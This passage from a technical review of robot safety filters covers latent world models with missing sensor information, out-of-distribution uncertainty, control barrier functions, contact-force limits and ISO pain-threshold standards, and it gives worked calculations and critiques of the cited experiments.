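In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) chose two tasks in which failures cannot be predicted from camera images, unlike the failures in the three tests above.

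In the first experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. Colour images show melted wax but not its temperature. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, because the observation does not reveal whether the robot is currently violating the constraint. They trained one filter on colour images and another on colour and thermal images, using 180 recorded lifts. The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

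The colour-only filter often intervened, on average well below the limit, but the action it rated safest usually left the pan on the hotplate. Its world model had not learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, so its value function did not rate lifting as safer.

In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and spilling more than five grains counted as failure. A camera shows spilled rice but not whether rice is about to come out, which is a prediction gap. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only world model assigned a spill probability below 20 per cent to more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

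### Measuring what an observation reveals

Engineers would like to find such gaps before a robot burns anything. Kim and colleagues propose estimating the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, or how uncertain it is without the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the observation is known. H(Y | X) is hard to compute exactly, so they train a simple linear classifier on the encoded observation and use its average prediction loss (cross-entropy) instead. This loss is never smaller than the true H(Y | X), so subtracting it from H(Y) gives, in principle, a lower bound on the information. They then divide this difference by H(Y) to get a share between 0 and 1.

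If 20 per cent of the images are unsafe, H(Y) is 0.72 bits. A classifier that ignores the image and always predicts a 20 per cent risk also has a loss of 0.72 bits, so the estimated information is zero. If it had to choose one label, it would always choose "safe" and be right 80 per cent of the time, so accuracy can be high even when the observation gives no information about safety.

| | Wax: colour | Wax: thermal | Wax: both | Rice: colour | Rice: touch | Rice: both |
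|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of label information | 22% | 80% | 85% | 96% | 22% | 97% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 84% | 99.5% |

The test shows the estimation gap in the wax task, where the colour images give 87 per cent accuracy but contain little of the necessary information. However, Kim and colleagues had only 40 new wax recordings for this test and kept four of them for the final evaluation. A low score can also mean that a linear classifier is too simple to extract information that is present.

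The test does not measure the prediction gap, because colour images show a spill clearly once it has happened. To measure it, Kim and colleagues ran each world model forward for 16 steps and compared the predicted safety labels with the real ones. Overall F1 scores for the rice task were nearly equal, at 0.988 for colour and 0.991 for colour and touch. When the two models disagreed, the model with touch was right 75 per cent of the time. This advantage has little effect on the overall scores because most moments in a recording are easy to classify.

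### Repairs for missing information

The simplest fix is to add the missing sensor to the robot. For the wax task, Kim and colleagues also tried using the thermal camera only during training. The world model received colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and thermal images. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without a thermal camera.

After the repair, the filter had learned which action to take but still not when to take it. The estimated share of label information was still only 15 per cent, consistent with the third section's result that an encoder cannot recover information missing from the image. The filter compensated by intervening early. With the thermal camera's scale converted to degrees, it intervened at about 67 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 4 °C, compared with about 71 °C and 1.5 °C for the filter that had the thermal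 camera at run time.

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues calibrated the filter's threshold without changing the world model. This filter simulates the next 16 proposed actions and switches to a prepared fallback if the predicted probability of failure exceeds the threshold at any point. They used the 50 recorded spills for conformal calibration and allowed the filter to miss 12 per cent of spills. The rule in the first section then sets the threshold at the sixth smallest of the 50 predicted probabilities. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model, so the filter with the colour-only model had to intervene even when the predicted probability of a spill was very low.

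Both calibrated filters let the robot spill in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle, or 14 per cent, close to the target. With an empty bottle, which is always safe to tilt, the filter with touch allowed the motion in 30 of 50 trials and the colour-only filter in 9. Calibration made the two filters about equally safe, but the one with less information refused more safe motions. The same thing happened in the ball maze in the previous section.

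### Situations outside the training data

A world model can also fail when the camera shows everything, if the robot reaches a situation that its training data do not cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The training data contain no runs in which the car enters a certain forbidden rectangle. When the world model predicts a path into the rectangle, the predicted images show the car suddenly jumping to a safe place. The value function learns from such predictions and rates the path as safe.

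Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It uses several extra networks (five for the manipulation tasks), each of which predicts the next latent state as a probability distribution. The uncertainty u is

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is a form of entropy that measures spread. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and u is zero. The outcome is random, but the networks agree on how random it is. If two networks predict equally wide distributions that do not overlap, u is ln 2, or 0.69. This separates a lack of data from ordinary randomness, which more data would not remove.

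The margin function then becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

with κ a positive constant. It is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds the threshold ε. Because the value function is computed from this margin, the filter can steer away from unfamiliar situations several steps in advance instead of merely raising an alarm on arrival.

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration on held-out familiar runs. The guarantee limits how often the filter flags familiar situations by mistake. It does not limit how many unfamiliar situations the filter misses, because no calibration set can contain examples of everything outside the data. They therefore claim a statistical assurance only for this component of the filter.

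In a car test whose training data included no failures, the calibrated filter correctly identified 95 per cent of unsafe states. Raising the threshold ε by 0.3 reduced this to 43 per cent.

Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The table shows the results from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
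|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a simpler measure of disagreement | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

The gap between 30 and 20 per cent is much too large to be due to chance over 1,000 runs. The simpler measure, which does not separate a lack of data from randomness, was about as safe but often stopped the arm from finishing. Even with the best of these filters, the stack fell in about a fifth of runs, a failure rate that any reachability certificate would rule out.

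In a hardware experiment, a person steered a robot arm through a game of Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower. The training data included 90 runs in which the tower collapsed, a small sample of the ways it can fall. Seo and colleagues later replayed 50 recorded collapses with each filter, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the original filter.

### Predictions that are wrong in the same way

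The networks in UNISafe learn from the same data, so their predictions can agree and all be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The images look ordinary and the networks' predictions agree, so UNISafe's uncertainty stays below its threshold until the car crashes.

The car also crashes with the adaptive filter of Huriot and colleagues from the previous section. The filter checks its predictions against a safety value learned in the same faulty world model, and for several steps after the car enters the zone, that value indicates the car is getting safer.

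At each step, Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one encoded from the new camera image. It uses adaptive conformal inference, the same updating rule that Huriot and colleagues use, to compute a radius from recent prediction errors. The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the next predicted state and uses the lowest value it finds.

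For example, the cart from the first section has a value of 0.2 when it is 1.2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, which is safe. If recent predictions have been wrong by up to 0.1 m and 0.2 m/s, the cart could be at 1.1 m and 2.2 m/s. Its value there is 1.1 − 1.21 = −0.11, so the filter brakes. If the predictions have been accurate, the radius is small and the filter does not intervene. A cap on the radius keeps the search away from latent states that correspond to no real situation.

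Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings of their hardware trials, the bound holds with a probability of at least 75 per cent. It allows the error to exceed the radius on up to a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps, which is 62 per cent of the steps in a run of 100. The bound also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and the filter's interventions can violate this condition. Cao and Bansal do not claim formal safety, and with these numbers the theorem adds little to the experimental evidence.

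In those trials, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and missing the bin counted as failure. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws under three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. All four filters rescued many of the failed throws under normal conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original latent filter and the one by Huriot and colleagues rescued very few, while UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many. When the images arrived ten frames (about 0.7 s) late, the best of the three older filters rescued half as many throws as the new one.

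The filter needs about 40 ms per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the 67 ms between commands. Replayed throws also favour it somewhat, since they don't test whether a policy can recover after an intervention. A live policy controlled the arm in a simulated task, which was to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The new filter left more of these runs unfinished when Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model, because the policy had not learned to resume from where the filter left the arm. UNISafe had even fewer failures under these disturbances, but it often stalled the arm.

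### Filtering without stalling the task

A switching filter can leave a task unfinished. A control barrier function intervenes more gently, and the first section showed that an exact value function can serve as one. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) explains why the value functions of latent filters do not work well as control barrier functions.

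Suppose a perfect classifier gives every cart in front of the wall a score of 1 and every cart beyond it a score of −1. The value is then 1 wherever the cart can still stop and −1 everywhere else. A cart with 10 m to spare has the same value as one that is about to pass its last braking point, so a barrier function based on these values brakes the cart at the last moment, just as a switching filter would, instead of slowing it gradually.

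Nakamura and colleagues prove that the steepest slope of the value function is at most

L_ℓ × max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}.

L_ℓ is the steepest slope of the margin function, γ is the discount factor, and L_f is the factor by which one time step can increase the distance between two states. The theorem therefore guarantees a smooth value function if the margin function is smooth and γL_f is below 1. The second condition is restrictive. For the cart with steps of 0.1 s, L_f is about 1.05, so γ has to stay below about 0.95, and the first section showed that a low γ can put the safety boundary in the wrong place.

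Their training method therefore adds a penalty that keeps the slope of ℓ moderate between safe and failed examples. It needs no labels beyond "safe" and "failed". Earlier filters learned their value functions mostly from the actions of the safety policy, which may never grasp the bag, so their values for ordinary task actions were unreliable. To correct this, Nakamura and colleagues take half of the imagined runs from the task policy. At run time, the filter can evaluate 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 ms. It picks the one closest to the proposed action among those that pass the barrier test.

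They returned to the bag of sweets for the hardware trials, with 20 runs from each of three starting arrangements.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function with the slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot stalled instead, so the number of safe lifts did not increase overall. In many of those cases, the smooth barrier function guided the robot to a safer grasp. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lift, a barrier function trained without the task policy's data let the robot spill in 20 per cent of runs, so the data mattered for safety as well as for finishing the task. All the stalls with the full method occurred in one arrangement, where the filter sometimes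 pushed the robot into positions that the task policy had not learned to handle.

### A humanoid and a blue bin

In the master's thesis *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) applied a latent filter to a Unitree G1, a walking robot 1.32 m tall. The filter corrects the robot's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, while a separate controller moves the joints. Li trained the filter in a simulated copy of a laboratory, with blue bins as obstacles, and compared using a camera, a LiDAR sensor (which measures distances with a laser) and both together. The basic filters learn directly from the simulator, without a world model.

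| Sensors used by the filter | Simulated runs with a collision | Real layouts with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49% | 10 of 10 |
| Camera | 30% | 8 of 10 |
| LiDAR | 20% | 3 of 10 |
| Camera and LiDAR | 18% | 2 of 10 |

The real layouts were harder because every one had a bin close to the robot's straight path, so it is fairer to compare the share of collisions that each filter removed. For the camera filter, this share fell from 39 per cent in simulation to 20 per cent on the real robot. For the filter with both sensors, it rose from 63 to 80 per cent. These real-world results are for filters trained entirely in simulation, before Li fine-tuned them on 157 recordings of the real robot.

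Adding a world model to predict the next latent state made little difference. In simulation, it lowered the camera filter's collision rate from 30 to 27 per cent and raised the LiDAR filter's from 20 to 23 per cent.

The failure set in this experiment contains every state in which the robot is less than 1 m from an obstacle. In simulation, the robot's closest approach to the centre of a bin averaged 0.84 m with the best filter. So the robot often entered the failure set despite the filter, and the 1 m boundary served mainly as a buffer against collisions.

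### What a small number of runs can show

Hardware trials are slow, and most of those described here have between 10 and 60 runs per filter. For k failures in n runs, Wilson's formula gives an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate:

(k + z²/2 ± z √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

In the original test with the bag of sweets, the robot spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter, which gives an interval of 48 to 89 per cent for the spill rate. With the filter it spilled in 4 of 15, which gives 11 to 52 per cent, slightly narrower than the exact interval in the first section. The observed difference is 47 percentage points, and combining the two intervals by a standard method gives a range of 11 to 69 points for the true difference. The filter almost certainly helped, but 15 runs are too few to show whether the improvement was modest or large.

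The block test is less conclusive, even with 50 runs per filter. The same calculation for 36 and 20 per cent gives a range from an increase of 2 percentage points to a reduction of 32, assuming the two sets of runs were independent. The wax test had only 20 runs per filter, but its result is much clearer because the filter using only colour images failed most of the time. Kim and colleagues give intervals for the rate of successful lifts of 4 to 39 per cent with colour images and 80 to 100 per cent with thermal images added.

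The experiments are not enough to establish that failures are rare. In trials of the smooth barrier function, the robot had no spills in 60 runs, but the true spill rate could still be 5 per cent, and those runs repeated only three starting arrangements. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot spills less than once in a thousand runs, an engineer would need 2,995 runs without a spill. These would take about 50 hours at one minute each, and the result would apply only to bags and starting positions like those in the test.

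## Experiments with force sensing, touch and contact-rich tasks

A robot that must not press too hard can measure the force directly, with a sensor in its wrist or touch sensors in its fingertips, whereas the camera-based filters in the previous section had to infer danger from images. But a force sensor detects nothing before contact, and its readings are noisy and slightly delayed. The robot therefore has to limit the first impact in advance by restricting its speed, its energy or the stiffness of the contact.

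### From energy to force

Suppose the moving part of an arm has mass m and hits a surface at speed v, and the surface behaves like a spring of stiffness k. At depth x the force is kx, and the spring has absorbed an energy of ½kx². The arm stops when the spring has absorbed all its kinetic energy E, so the peak force is

F = √(2Ek) = v√(mk).

A limit of 50 N therefore allows an energy of 50²/(2k). This is 0.017 J for a stiffness k of 75,000 N/m and 0.125 J for 10,000 N/m. If the moving mass is 4 kg, the highest safe speeds are about 0.09 and 0.25 m/s.

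If the arm hits the stiffer surface at 0.25 m/s, the force passes 50 N after 2.7 ms and peaks at 137 N after 11 ms. A sensor that reads every 4 ms may show nothing unusual until the force is over the limit, and the arm then needs time to brake.

A soft cover on the arm makes the contact force depend less on the stiffness of the surface. Two springs in series are softer than either alone, so a 10,000 N/m cover against a 75,000 N/m surface has a combined stiffness of 8,800 N/m. Even against a rigid wall, the combined stiffness is no higher than the cover's, so an energy limit of 0.125 J keeps the force within 50 N as long as the cover can compress by 5 mm.

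The spring model includes only the arm's energy at contact, but the motors can keep pushing afterwards. At 1 cm/s, a 4 kg arm has only 0.0002 J of kinetic energy. If its controller keeps driving it into the stiffer surface at that speed, the force still reaches 50 N after 67 ms. A force sensor is useful here because the controller has time to react.

### An energy limit for handovers

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a robot to pick a screw out of a person's palm, a task in which it can hardly avoid touching the hand. The reward favours reaching the hand quickly, moving smoothly and keeping the contact force well below 50 N, which they take as the threshold of discomfort. With a reward only for reaching, the force exceeded 50 N in 52 per cent of simulated runs. Adding a reward for gentle contact reduced this to 13 per cent,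 and the full reward reduced it to 0.2 per cent. The final policy completed about 87 per cent of its handovers, compared with 56 and 33 per cent for two standard methods of constrained reinforcement learning.

On the real robot, a UR3e arm, a shield scales down any commanded velocity that would give the arm more than 0.30 J of kinetic energy. For the assumed moving mass of 0.93 kg, this caps the speed at 0.80 m/s. The energy cap is simple to prove if the arm follows its commands. Mulkana and colleagues also conclude that the cap guarantees a contact force below 50 N, because force scales with the rate of change of momentum. But that rate depends on how abruptly the arm stops, and therefore on stiffness, which their argument omits.

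In the spring model, 0.30 J produces a peak of 77 N at 10,000 N/m and 212 N at 75,000 N/m. The cap guarantees a peak of at most 50 N only for contacts softer than about 4,200 N/m. A hand free to recoil absorbs less energy. With the simulation's 0.5 kg hand, the peaks fall to 46 and 125 N, so the stiffer contact still exceeds the limit. A hand resting on a table cannot recoil. The assumed mass is also doubtful, since the gripper alone weighs about 0.9 kg. If the true moving mass were 4 kg, the same top speed would allow 1.3 J.

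The measured forces were much lower than these figures. Twelve people each did 30 handovers, with five objects in two positions. The force stayed below 10 N in all 360 trials and below 7 N in 95 per cent of them. A collision at the full 0.30 J would stay below 10 N only if the contact were softer than about 170 N/m, so the policy had probably slowed the arm well before it touched the hand. There were no hardware trials without the shield, so the results do not show how much it contributed.

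If the trials were independent, they would rule out forces above 50 N in more than about 0.8 per cent of trials. But only 12 people took part, and the forces differed noticeably between them. Participants were also told to act cautiously, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot, which came within 1 cm of its target in only half of 30 separate reaching tests. A distracted person might not help.

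### Limiting the force during contact

Once a robot touches something, a control barrier function can use the measured force. In *Barrier functions enable safety-conscious force-feedback control*, Dawson, Garrett and colleagues (2022) derived a controller based on such a function directly from the largest forces and torques a user allows. They demonstrated it with a person and a robot handling a bulky object together.

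Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Guarding Force*, extended the approach to surfaces whose stiffness and position are known only roughly. The smoothed-contact filters in the fourth section predict the next force from a contact model. This controller starts from an assumed stiffness K and corrects it with the sensor. For motion in one direction, it limits the speed v into the surface to

v ≤ [β(F_max − F) − r − σ] / K.

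F is the measured force, F_max is the limit and β sets how quickly the force may approach it. The term r estimates how fast the force is departing from what the assumed spring would produce, and σ allows for the error in r.

With K = 200 N/m, β = 10 per second and a limit of 5 N, the robot can move at up to 0.1 m/s when the measured force is 3 N and up to 0.025 m/s when it is 4.5 N, if the assumed spring is correct and σ is zero. If the real surface is stiffer, the force rises faster than expected, r becomes positive and the robot has to slow down further.

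Wang and colleagues prove that the force never exceeds the limit during contact. The proof assumes that the force starts below the limit, the joints follow their commanded velocities, and the mismatch between the real and assumed surfaces changes smoothly, with a known bound. It does not cover the instant of first contact, where the energy calculation still applies.

In the hardware tests, a UR3e arm pressed repeatedly on springs, sponges and combinations of the two, with force limits between 3 and 9 N. The real surface was 11 mm higher than the controller assumed. At a stiffness of 200 N/m, that error alone amounts to 2.2 N of force. The tested controller kept the force within the limit in the reported runs, while a conventional compliant controller exceeded it in several. The tests covered only a few materials and had too few repetitions to estimate a failure rate.

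The soft materials also gave the controller plenty of time to react. It received data 50 times a second, and at 0.025 m/s the arm moves 0.5 mm between readings. On a 200 N/m spring this adds 0.1 N, but on a 75,000 N/m surface it would add 37.5 N, several times the limit. The theorem treats time as continuous, so it does not account for the gap between readings.

Force limits are harder to enforce on robots that take torque commands, because a torque changes the acceleration first, then the velocity, and then the position that determines the force. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes this delay as a recurring difficulty for barrier functions. Wang and colleagues avoid it in their experiments by commanding joint velocities. Their extension to torque control has to estimate one more derivative of the mismatch.

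### Holding an object without crushing or dropping it

A grasp has both a lower and an upper force limit. The lower limit prevents slipping, because a contact with friction coefficient μ and normal force N can resist a sideways force of at most μN. In *Robust Adaptive Safe Robotic Grasping with Tactile Sensing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) wrote both limits as barrier functions and tested them on a Shadow Hand, a robot hand with 17 magnetic touch sensors in each fingertip. Their controller uses touch to measure the force it has to keep within these limits, whereas the rice-pouring test in the previous section used touch to help a world model predict a spill.

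Kim and colleagues model the contact as a spring with damping and compare four filters. The standard filter treats the model as exact. The robust filter allows for the worst disturbance within a fixed range, and the adaptive filter adjusts its estimates of stiffness and damping as it works. The fourth filter uses the hand's motion to estimate the disturbance and compensates for it. The safety theorems for the last three filters assume known bounds on the model's errors.

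In the hardware tests, the desired grip force was deliberately set to exceed the limit, so the filter had to intervene. The table gives the smallest margin to the upper force limit, in newtons. A negative number means the fingers squeezed too hard.

| Filter | Wooden cube, limit 3 N | Plastic cylinder, limit 3 N | Bearing housing, limit 3.5 N | Lab glassware, limit 2.5 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.198 | −0.159 | −0.085 | −0.353 |
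| Robust | 0.248 | 0.252 | 0.195 | 0.064 |
| Adaptive | 0.049 | 0.195 | 0.187 | 0.010 |
| With disturbance estimate | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.078 | 0.003 |

The standard filter also broke the slip condition with all four objects, while the other three filters kept both conditions in every reported test. Their margins depend partly on sensor accuracy. The touch sensors produce magnetic readings, which Kim and colleagues converted to newtons by fitting a straight line between those readings and a reference force sensor's measurements. An error of 0.004 N in that fit would be enough to turn the smallest margin into a violation.

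Friction was harder to establish. Kim and colleagues tuned the friction coefficient μ for each object to match the lightest grip that held it without slipping, and got values from 0.055 for the cube to 0.67 for the housing. If the two fingers share the weight equally, all four values correspond to almost the same minimum grip, about 0.9 N. The tuned coefficients may therefore reflect the hand and its sensors more than the materials. A robot picking up an unfamiliar glass would not have a tuned coefficient in advance, and without a reliable value the proof cannot rule out a slip.

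### A compliant arm and a hard boundary

Large arms for mining and construction have a different problem, because they can push with thousands of newtons. Impedance control makes an arm behave as if a spring connected it to its target. If the target is 10 cm behind a wall's surface, an arm with a spring stiffness of 20,000 N/m comes to rest pressing on the wall with 2,000 N. Lowering the stiffness to 3,000 N/m reduces the force to 300 N.

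In *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions*, Barjini, Bahari and Mattila (2026) lower the stiffness between these two values as the arm approaches a wall or ceiling. A separate barrier function keeps the tip of the arm 5 cm away from both surfaces and the arm's linear actuators within their range of travel. The joints never follow their commands perfectly, so the filter allows for an error of 1.2 times the largest one in earlier simulations. The proof holds while the error stays below this allowance.

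In a simulation that commanded the arm to move past both surfaces, the original controller produced a peak force of 20.8 kN. Variable stiffness alone reduced this to 1.5 kN, still about 30 times the limit for the handover robot. With the barrier function, the arm never touched anything, so the force was zero.

The force reduction comes from runs in which the arm made contact, and no theorem limited the force in those runs. The proof applied only to runs without contact. This suits an arm that should stay away from a tunnel wall, but an arm that has to drill into the wall would need a barrier on force, like the one Wang and colleagues tested. Barjini and colleagues have not yet validated their controller on the physical machine.

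### Nudging bottles in clutter

A robot reaching to the back of a full shelf may have to push other objects aside. In *Learning to Nudge*, Jin, Shinde and colleagues (2026) allow such contact and define failure as tilting any bottle by more than 15°. They simulated a Franka arm whose gripper moves in a horizontal plane among 20 cm tall bottles of varying mass and friction.

Modelling every possible push between 40 bottles would be impractical, so a neural network scores one bottle at a time. Its inputs are the robot's next position relative to the bottle and the bottle's recent movements, which give indirect information about neighbouring bottles. For example, a bottle that drifts left when the robot pushes it forward is probably leaning on another one. The filter gives each motion the lowest score over all bottles. If the proposed motion's score is negative, the filter picks the closest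 sampled alternative with a score of at least zero. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of bottles.

The network learned from scenes with four bottles. The first version was so cautious that the robot often froze in dense scenes. Jin and colleagues then restarted simulations from states near the network's safety boundary, tried the action the network rated safest and corrected the labels to match the outcomes.

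They tested the result in 100 random runs for each number of bottles. With 4 or 10 bottles, no bottle exceeded the limit. With 20 and 40 there were violations, and the largest tilt in those runs averaged 17.7° and 18.9°. A bottle of this shape with evenly distributed mass falls at about 27°, so a typical violation would not have knocked it over. When the robot moved straight to its goal, the corresponding averages were between 46° and 68°.

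The theorem behind the method requires a safety margin at least as large as the effect of the prediction error on the barrier value. Jin and colleagues chose margins of 0.01 and 0.02 without deriving either from a measured error, and the smaller one led to more violations. So no theorem covers the trained network, even for four bottles. All the tests used exact positions and tilts from the simulator. On a real shelf, a camera would have to measure them while the arm and the front row block its view.

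### Legged robots

A walking robot makes and breaks contact at every step, but it rarely needs a precise limit on the force at its feet. Failure usually means a fall or a collision involving its body. Simulators calculate foot contacts, so engineers can train a learned filter on simulated falls without listing the contact modes that make hybrid reachability so hard to compute, as the fourth section described.

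The gameplay filter, which Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the full 36-dimensional dynamics of a quadruped. In simulation, a safety policy learns to keep the robot upright while an adversary learns to make it fall. At run time, the filter simulates a short contest between the two after each proposed action and blocks the action if the simulated robot falls.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same kind of game, with 62 observed quantities and 12 control inputs, to train a safety filter for each of two competing robots. The training algorithm, MAGICS, converges to a local minimax solution, where neither side can gain from a small change in its policy. This result covers only opponents similar to the one found in training, whereas a grid solution covers every disturbance in the permitted range. A very different attack, such as a push from another direction,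 might still succeed.

In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Unitree Go2 quadruped has to jump a 25 cm gap. The margin function combines the height of the trunk, its tilt and any contact force on parts other than the feet. In simulation, the learned adversary can push anywhere on the trunk with up to 30 N. In 1,000 simulated episodes per filter, a filter that only avoided failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. A reach-avoid filter often got it across, but did not require it to stay upright after landing. The new filter, which also requires continued safety on the far side, succeeded significantly more often than both. The robot also made the jump in hardware.

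Other filters use less of the robot's dynamics or none at all. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) computes a safety value from the robot's current observations, so the filter doesn't need a map or any knowledge of the walking controller it protects. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) leaves the walking policy unchanged and adjusts the planned foot positions it receives. Both methods worked in simulation and on real quadrupeds, and Shirwatkar and colleagues report far fewer safety violations in dense clutter.

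*FAITH* (2026) describes a filter that chooses the action with the lowest predicted harm, so it can still help when a fall is unavoidable, unlike a filter that can only accept or reject actions. This is useful for a humanoid, which can fall onto its arms or its head, but it does not guarantee that the harm stays below any limit.

All these filters depend on how well the simulator represents the real ground. Random or adversarial pushes during training can compensate for some of the mismatch between the two, but no theorem shows that a 30 N push covers the effect of wet leaves or a loose paving stone.

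### What counts as safe, and where guarantees are missing

Zhang and colleagues find several definitions of safety in research on contact-rich tasks. Some papers define it as a limit on force or energy. Others define it as stability, or as keeping the robot within a set of permitted states, which is the definition closest to reachability analysis. Statistical definitions limit the probability of harm, and research on robots that assist people also considers comfort and trust.

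A robot can satisfy one definition of safety and violate another. Zhang and colleagues point out that a stable controller can exceed the permitted force while returning to its target force after a disturbance.

The survey identifies changes of contact as a particular weakness, because a single smooth certificate often stops being valid when the contact mode changes. It is also hard to tell which method works best, because no benchmark compares them on the same contact task under the same conditions. The survey's comparison relies on scores from 1 to 5 that two of its authors assigned. For future experiments, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting task success, the number and severity of violations, the variation between training runs, and physical measurements such as peak force.

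Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot motions. Zhang and colleagues distinguish choosing a sensible plan from carrying it out with acceptable force. A model may correctly identify a painted surface as fragile, yet the arm can still press on it too hard. Large internet collections of text and images contain almost no measurements of contact forces or near misses, so the models have little data for learning how much force is safe.

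In current systems, a separate layer therefore has to provide the guarantee on force. The model converts an instruction such as "do not exceed 5 N on the cable" into a numerical limit, and a compliant controller or safety filter enforces it. If the model mistakenly assigns the cable a limit of 50 N, the filter will enforce 50 N unless an engineer has also given it a lower limit that the model cannot change.

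## Measured force limits and industrial certification

Factories already use robots that may touch people, without a proof that the controller is safe. The company that installs the robot works out where the finished machine could hit or trap someone, measures the force and pressure there, and compares the readings with a limit for the body part at risk.

### How much pressure hurts

The best-known limits appear in ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016. Its limits for clamping by small, hard surfaces come from a University of Mainz study, funded by German accident insurers and summarised in DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. A machine pressed a small metal probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, with steadily rising force, until the participant signalled that it had begun to hurt. The median threshold was 15 N at the jaw muscle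 and 58 N at the tip of the index finger. Fingertip thresholds varied widely, from 35 N or less for the most sensitive tenth of participants to at least 102 N for the least sensitive tenth.

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* that these clamping limits correspond to the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, so three quarters of such a group would feel pain before the load reached the limit. They cite early findings that injury takes more force, with bruising or swelling starting at about three times the load that begins to hurt.

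The limits for impacts and blunt surfaces had weaker support, because the ISO committee estimated them from older literature. To replace them, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 points on the body, using a hand-cranked press for clamping and a pendulum for impacts. The pendulum weighed 6.5 or 16.5 kg and struck a little faster each time, up to 1.25 m/s, until the participant reported pain. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before an impact. Women and men had different pain thresholds in many parts of the body, so the team based its proposed limits on a workforce that is 70 per cent male.

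### Clamped or free to move

ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps a body part, from transient contact, in which the body part can recoil. People tolerate a brief blow better than sustained pressure. For the palm, Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of 150 N for clamping by a blunt surface and 330 N for an impact. Across all the points they tested, the impact limits for blunt surfaces averaged 1.8 times the clamping limits.

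Each body part needs both a pressure limit and a force limit. Behrens and Pliske (2019) write in *Human-Robot Collaboration* that the permitted force rises in proportion to the contact area until it reaches the force limit, and then stays constant. The proposed clamping limits for the palm are 60 N/cm² and 150 N. If the pressure is even, the permitted force is 60 N over 1 cm² and reaches 150 N at 2.5 cm². A 10 cm² pad may therefore press with only 150 N, although the pressure limit alone would allow 600 N.

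### The 2025 standards and the test

In February 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. Part 2, ISO (2025), covers complete installations and incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. It drops the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application, including the tool, workpiece and program, can qualify as collaborative. The limits and the advice on testing them are in informative annexes, which provide guidance and not requirements.

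*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) lists energy limits from the final draft of Part 2: 0.49 J for the hand, 1.6 J for the chest and 0.11 J for the face. At a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, the spring formula from the previous section gives a peak force of 271 N for the hand limit and 128 N for the face limit.

A separate specification, ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023), sets out how to measure the force and pressure of contact. An engineer puts an instrument with force and pressure sensors where the robot could hit or trap someone. The instrument imitates the stiffness of the body part, and the robot runs into it. For an impact, the sensor unit either moves on contact, as a free arm would, or stays fixed, in which case the engineer converts the reading. The engineer compares the peak in the first half-second with the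 transient limit, and the force that remains after that with the clamping limit.

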